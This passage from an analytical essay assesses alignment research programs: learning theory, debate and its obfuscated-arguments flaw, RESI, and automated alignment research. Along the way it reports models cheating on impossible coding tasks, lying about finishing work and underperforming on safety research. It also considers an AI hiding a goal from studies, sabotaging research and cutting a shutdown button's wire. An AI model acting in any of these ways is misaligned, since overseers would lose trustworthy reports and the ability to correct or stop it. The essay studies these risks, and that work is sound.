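Vanessa Kosoy wants to define alignment mathematically and then prove that some learning algorithm achieves it. Much of the work so far concerns regret, which is how much worse an agent does than it would have done with the best strategy. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, an agent with a regret of 100 points over 10,000 decisions has a regret of 1,000 over a million, so its average regret per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. In 2024 Kosoy proved limits on regret for a gambler who chooses among slot machines without knowing their exact odds. The gambler knows only what kinds of odds are possible, and on every play an opponent may pick the worst odds that the chosen machine allows.

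This kind of guarantee improves in one respect on MIRI's logical induction, which guaranteed good behavior in the long run but gave poor guarantees of how soon. In other respects, this is the closest of the four programs to agent foundations. Its main theory is infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI once highlighted as its own work. The agents are idealized, and a correct theorem about slot machines may be useless to someone training a language model. Resolution's founders write that for some simple learning algorithms there are guarantees that an AI will become acceptably safe with enough training, but that there are none for neural networks or anything else powerful enough to become AGI. Kosoy, who expects AGI fairly late, has given no date by which the agenda should produce results.

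### Debate and other forms of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose one AI defends a false claim with an argument of a million steps. Its opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the person can check it.

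This works only if the honest debater knows where the error is. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix one, which researchers now call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only insist that a flaw existed, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out. Irving says nobody has a good solution and every other form of scalable oversight may run into the same problem. He adds that today's AI debaters lose accuracy after a few exchanges, so experiments on them can't show what superintelligent debaters would do.

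Like agent foundations, the theory of debate begins with idealized reasoners, but it is much closer to practical use. The leading companies already have models help supervise other models, so a theorem that one method fails where another works could change what they do. Barnes's experiments also exposed the flaw in debate fairly early, and theorists could then describe it exactly.

### What each explanation predicts

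| Program | Features shared with MIRI's work | Time to pay off | If MIRI's research failed | If MIRI ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | An idealized learner | Resolution hopes for two to three years | A weak warning, since researchers can test it on real networks | Continue only if it can soon change how companies train models |
| Heuristic arguments | Key concepts still lack definitions | Possible verdict in 6 to 12 months; full success would take longer | A moderate warning until it works on trained networks | A long shot, but one that can fail early |
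| Learning-theoretic agenda | Idealized agents, distance from machine learning, little practical feedback | No stated date, probably many years | The strongest warning of the four | Stop, unless a pause or a late deadline is likely |
| Debate | Idealized debaters and judges | Months if the mathematics is shallow, decades if it is deep | A weak warning, since companies use related methods | Depends almost entirely on how hard the remaining problem is |

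None of the four programs shares the secrecy of the 2017 program. The two explanations have nearly the same implications for Kosoy's agenda, so a funder who wants to support it needs a reason to reject both. The most obvious reason is a belief that AGI is further off than MIRI thinks, which would also make AGI less likely to resemble today's networks. The implications for singular learning theory differ more. Someone who thinks MIRI was just pursuing the wrong research can support it without much worry, while someone who shares MIRI's pessimism has to ask what it could change in the next two or three years.

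A fifth program is too new to judge by its results. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was founded by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. RESI takes cryptography as its model. People once built codes by trial and error and patched them whenever someone broke them. Then cryptographers defined what it means for a code to be secure and invented methods that meet the definition, given stated assumptions about which calculations are hard. RESI wants to do the same for superintelligence but hasn't yet settled what its working groups will study.

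Cryptography is an encouraging precedent for anyone who worries that MIRI's theory was too far from practice, because its definitions led to tools that billions of people use. It is less encouraging about speed, because researchers published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976 and it didn't reach ordinary web browsers until the mid-1990s. On its website, RESI asks whether its own approach is fast enough and answers that it has to be. It adds that definitions and proofs of impossibility can be useful before the theory is complete, and that it will use AI from the start.

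### Would faster research change the answer?

These timelines all assume that theorists work at roughly their old speed, which AI has made doubtful. Resolution's founders argued in June 2026 that automated alignment research might now be possible, partly because AI had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Progress has been faster since then. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof that a computer could check was ready the next day.

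Resolution argues that theory should gain more from automation than experiments do, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when researchers have to choose among many directions. AI can produce far more claims than people can read, but checking a formal proof takes no human judgment. Irving adds that AI companies can train models best on tasks where a computer can check whether they succeeded, such as proving theorems.

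A second way to catch errors can help a lot. In the earlier example of fallible reviewers, only 8 percent of the solutions they accepted were correct. If each solution also has to pass an equally good test that makes unrelated mistakes, the figure rises to 45 percent. This is why Resolution calls for both proofs and experiments.

The main objection is that the hard part of alignment theory may be deciding what to prove. Mathematicians had an exact statement of the local smoothing conjecture for 35 years before AI proved it, but nobody has an exact statement of alignment. Armstrong's proposal for the shutdown button shows how a correct proof can leave out an important requirement. A computer could have verified that his AI would be indifferent between finishing its task and shutting down. But the theorem didn't require the button to keep working, so verifying it wouldn't have revealed that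 the same AI might cut the button's wire.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) develops this objection in detail. Irving, Resolution's chief researcher, coauthored the paper, which is the best argument against Resolution's plan. It calls proving a theorem a "crisp" task, because experts reliably agree on whether it has been done. Deciding what the theorem implies about a real AI is a "fuzzy" task, and on many fuzzy tasks human judgment is wrong in consistent ways. An AI trained to please human judges will make the mistakes that those judges overlook. It may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers won't know to look for them. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but if the final judgment that a superintelligence is safe is wrong, the superintelligence could kill the people who would have corrected the error.

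They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose an AI is secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and each of ten studies has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all would miss the goal if it were false, the chance is at least one in twenty. Studies by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. Debate doesn't yet solve this, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, while judging safety requires weighing many uncertain and related findings. If one AI writes a theory and also designs the test of it, the two may contain related mistakes, which could undo much of the benefit of combining proofs with experiments.

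These arguments assume the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging the research. Even so, recent models are unreliable when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks 29 percent of the time. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that the newer GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

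Automated experiments already work well when people can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten common faults, including deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. The agents reduced every fault, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen. For seven of the faults, experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers couldn't. Agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

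That last result is some evidence against the view that automated research needs human taste. But people chose the tests, and that step resembles choosing a definition. Chen and colleagues limited themselves to measurable faults partly because they accepted the warning from Bowkis and colleagues about tasks that are hard to supervise. Their success also makes it harder for theorists to raise money, since a funder can now buy a lot of measurable progress on current models very cheaply. That progress shows little about whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

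### Which of MIRI's failures could AI repair?

In the earlier model, making research ten times faster helped a slow program far more than a misdirected one, so AI would help most if MIRI's work was sound but slow. The benefit is smaller if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose theorists spend half their time on proofs and half on finding the right definitions, and AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster. The research as a whole then goes only about twice as fast. If a slow program has nine years left and an average of 50 years of work to do, doubling its speed raises its chance of success from 0.16 to 0.30, while a tenfold speedup would raise it to 0.83.

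Quick proofs may speed up the search for definitions too. Irving hopes that researchers will be able to try out definitions while AI looks for proofs and counterexamples. If an AI could find the cut wire within minutes of seeing Armstrong's proposal, theorists could discard many bad definitions in a day. This would partly fix the problem of weak feedback that MIRI had. It could also bring theory closer to machine learning, because AI agents can easily test whether a concept from the theory matches anything inside a trained network. An AI critic could even give a secret program some of the criticism that it can't get from outsiders, though copies of one model are a poor substitute for independent teams. If a theory of ideal agents has no bearing on the systems people build, faster proofs won't change that, but they might save years by showing it sooner.

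AI is also speeding up the work that brings the deadline closer. The chance of finishing depends on the ratio between the time left and the time needed, so if both shrink tenfold, the chance stays the same. If research becomes ten times faster and the deadline moves from nine years away to three, the program with 50 years of work has a 45 percent chance, up from 16 percent but below the 83 percent it would have had with the old deadline. Automation therefore weakens the pessimistic case against slow theory only if it helps alignment more than it helps AI development in general. Irving fears it will help alignment less, because developers can measure whether a model has become more capable and correct their mistakes as they go, while a mistake about the alignment of a superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

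### What to ask before citing MIRI

MIRI retreated twice, for different reasons, so an argument that uses it as a precedent needs to specify which retreat it means. MIRI gave up the 2017 program in December 2020 mainly because progress was slow, and it parted with the Agent Foundations team in June 2024 mainly because its leaders thought time was short. Combining these reasons as if they applied to a single program conflates the two cases.

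A funder who objects to a program's direction should be able to name a feature it shares with MIRI's work and explain how that feature harmed MIRI's work. Being theoretical isn't enough, since debate and singular learning theory are also theoretical but have little else in common with the 2017 program. A funder who objects that the work is too slow should ask whether they would fund it if AGI were 30 years away. If they would, their objection is about the deadline, and it applies equally to any experimental project that needs as long. They should then decide whether they really share MIRI's forecast and its view that the problem is hard, or have only adopted them along with MIRI's conclusion.

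Researchers can ask what result would make them stop, and by when. Christiano has given an approximate answer for ARC, but Soares gave donors no such date for the 2017 program. Researchers who rely on AI to speed up their work can also ask who chooses the definitions and how anyone would find out if those choices were bad.
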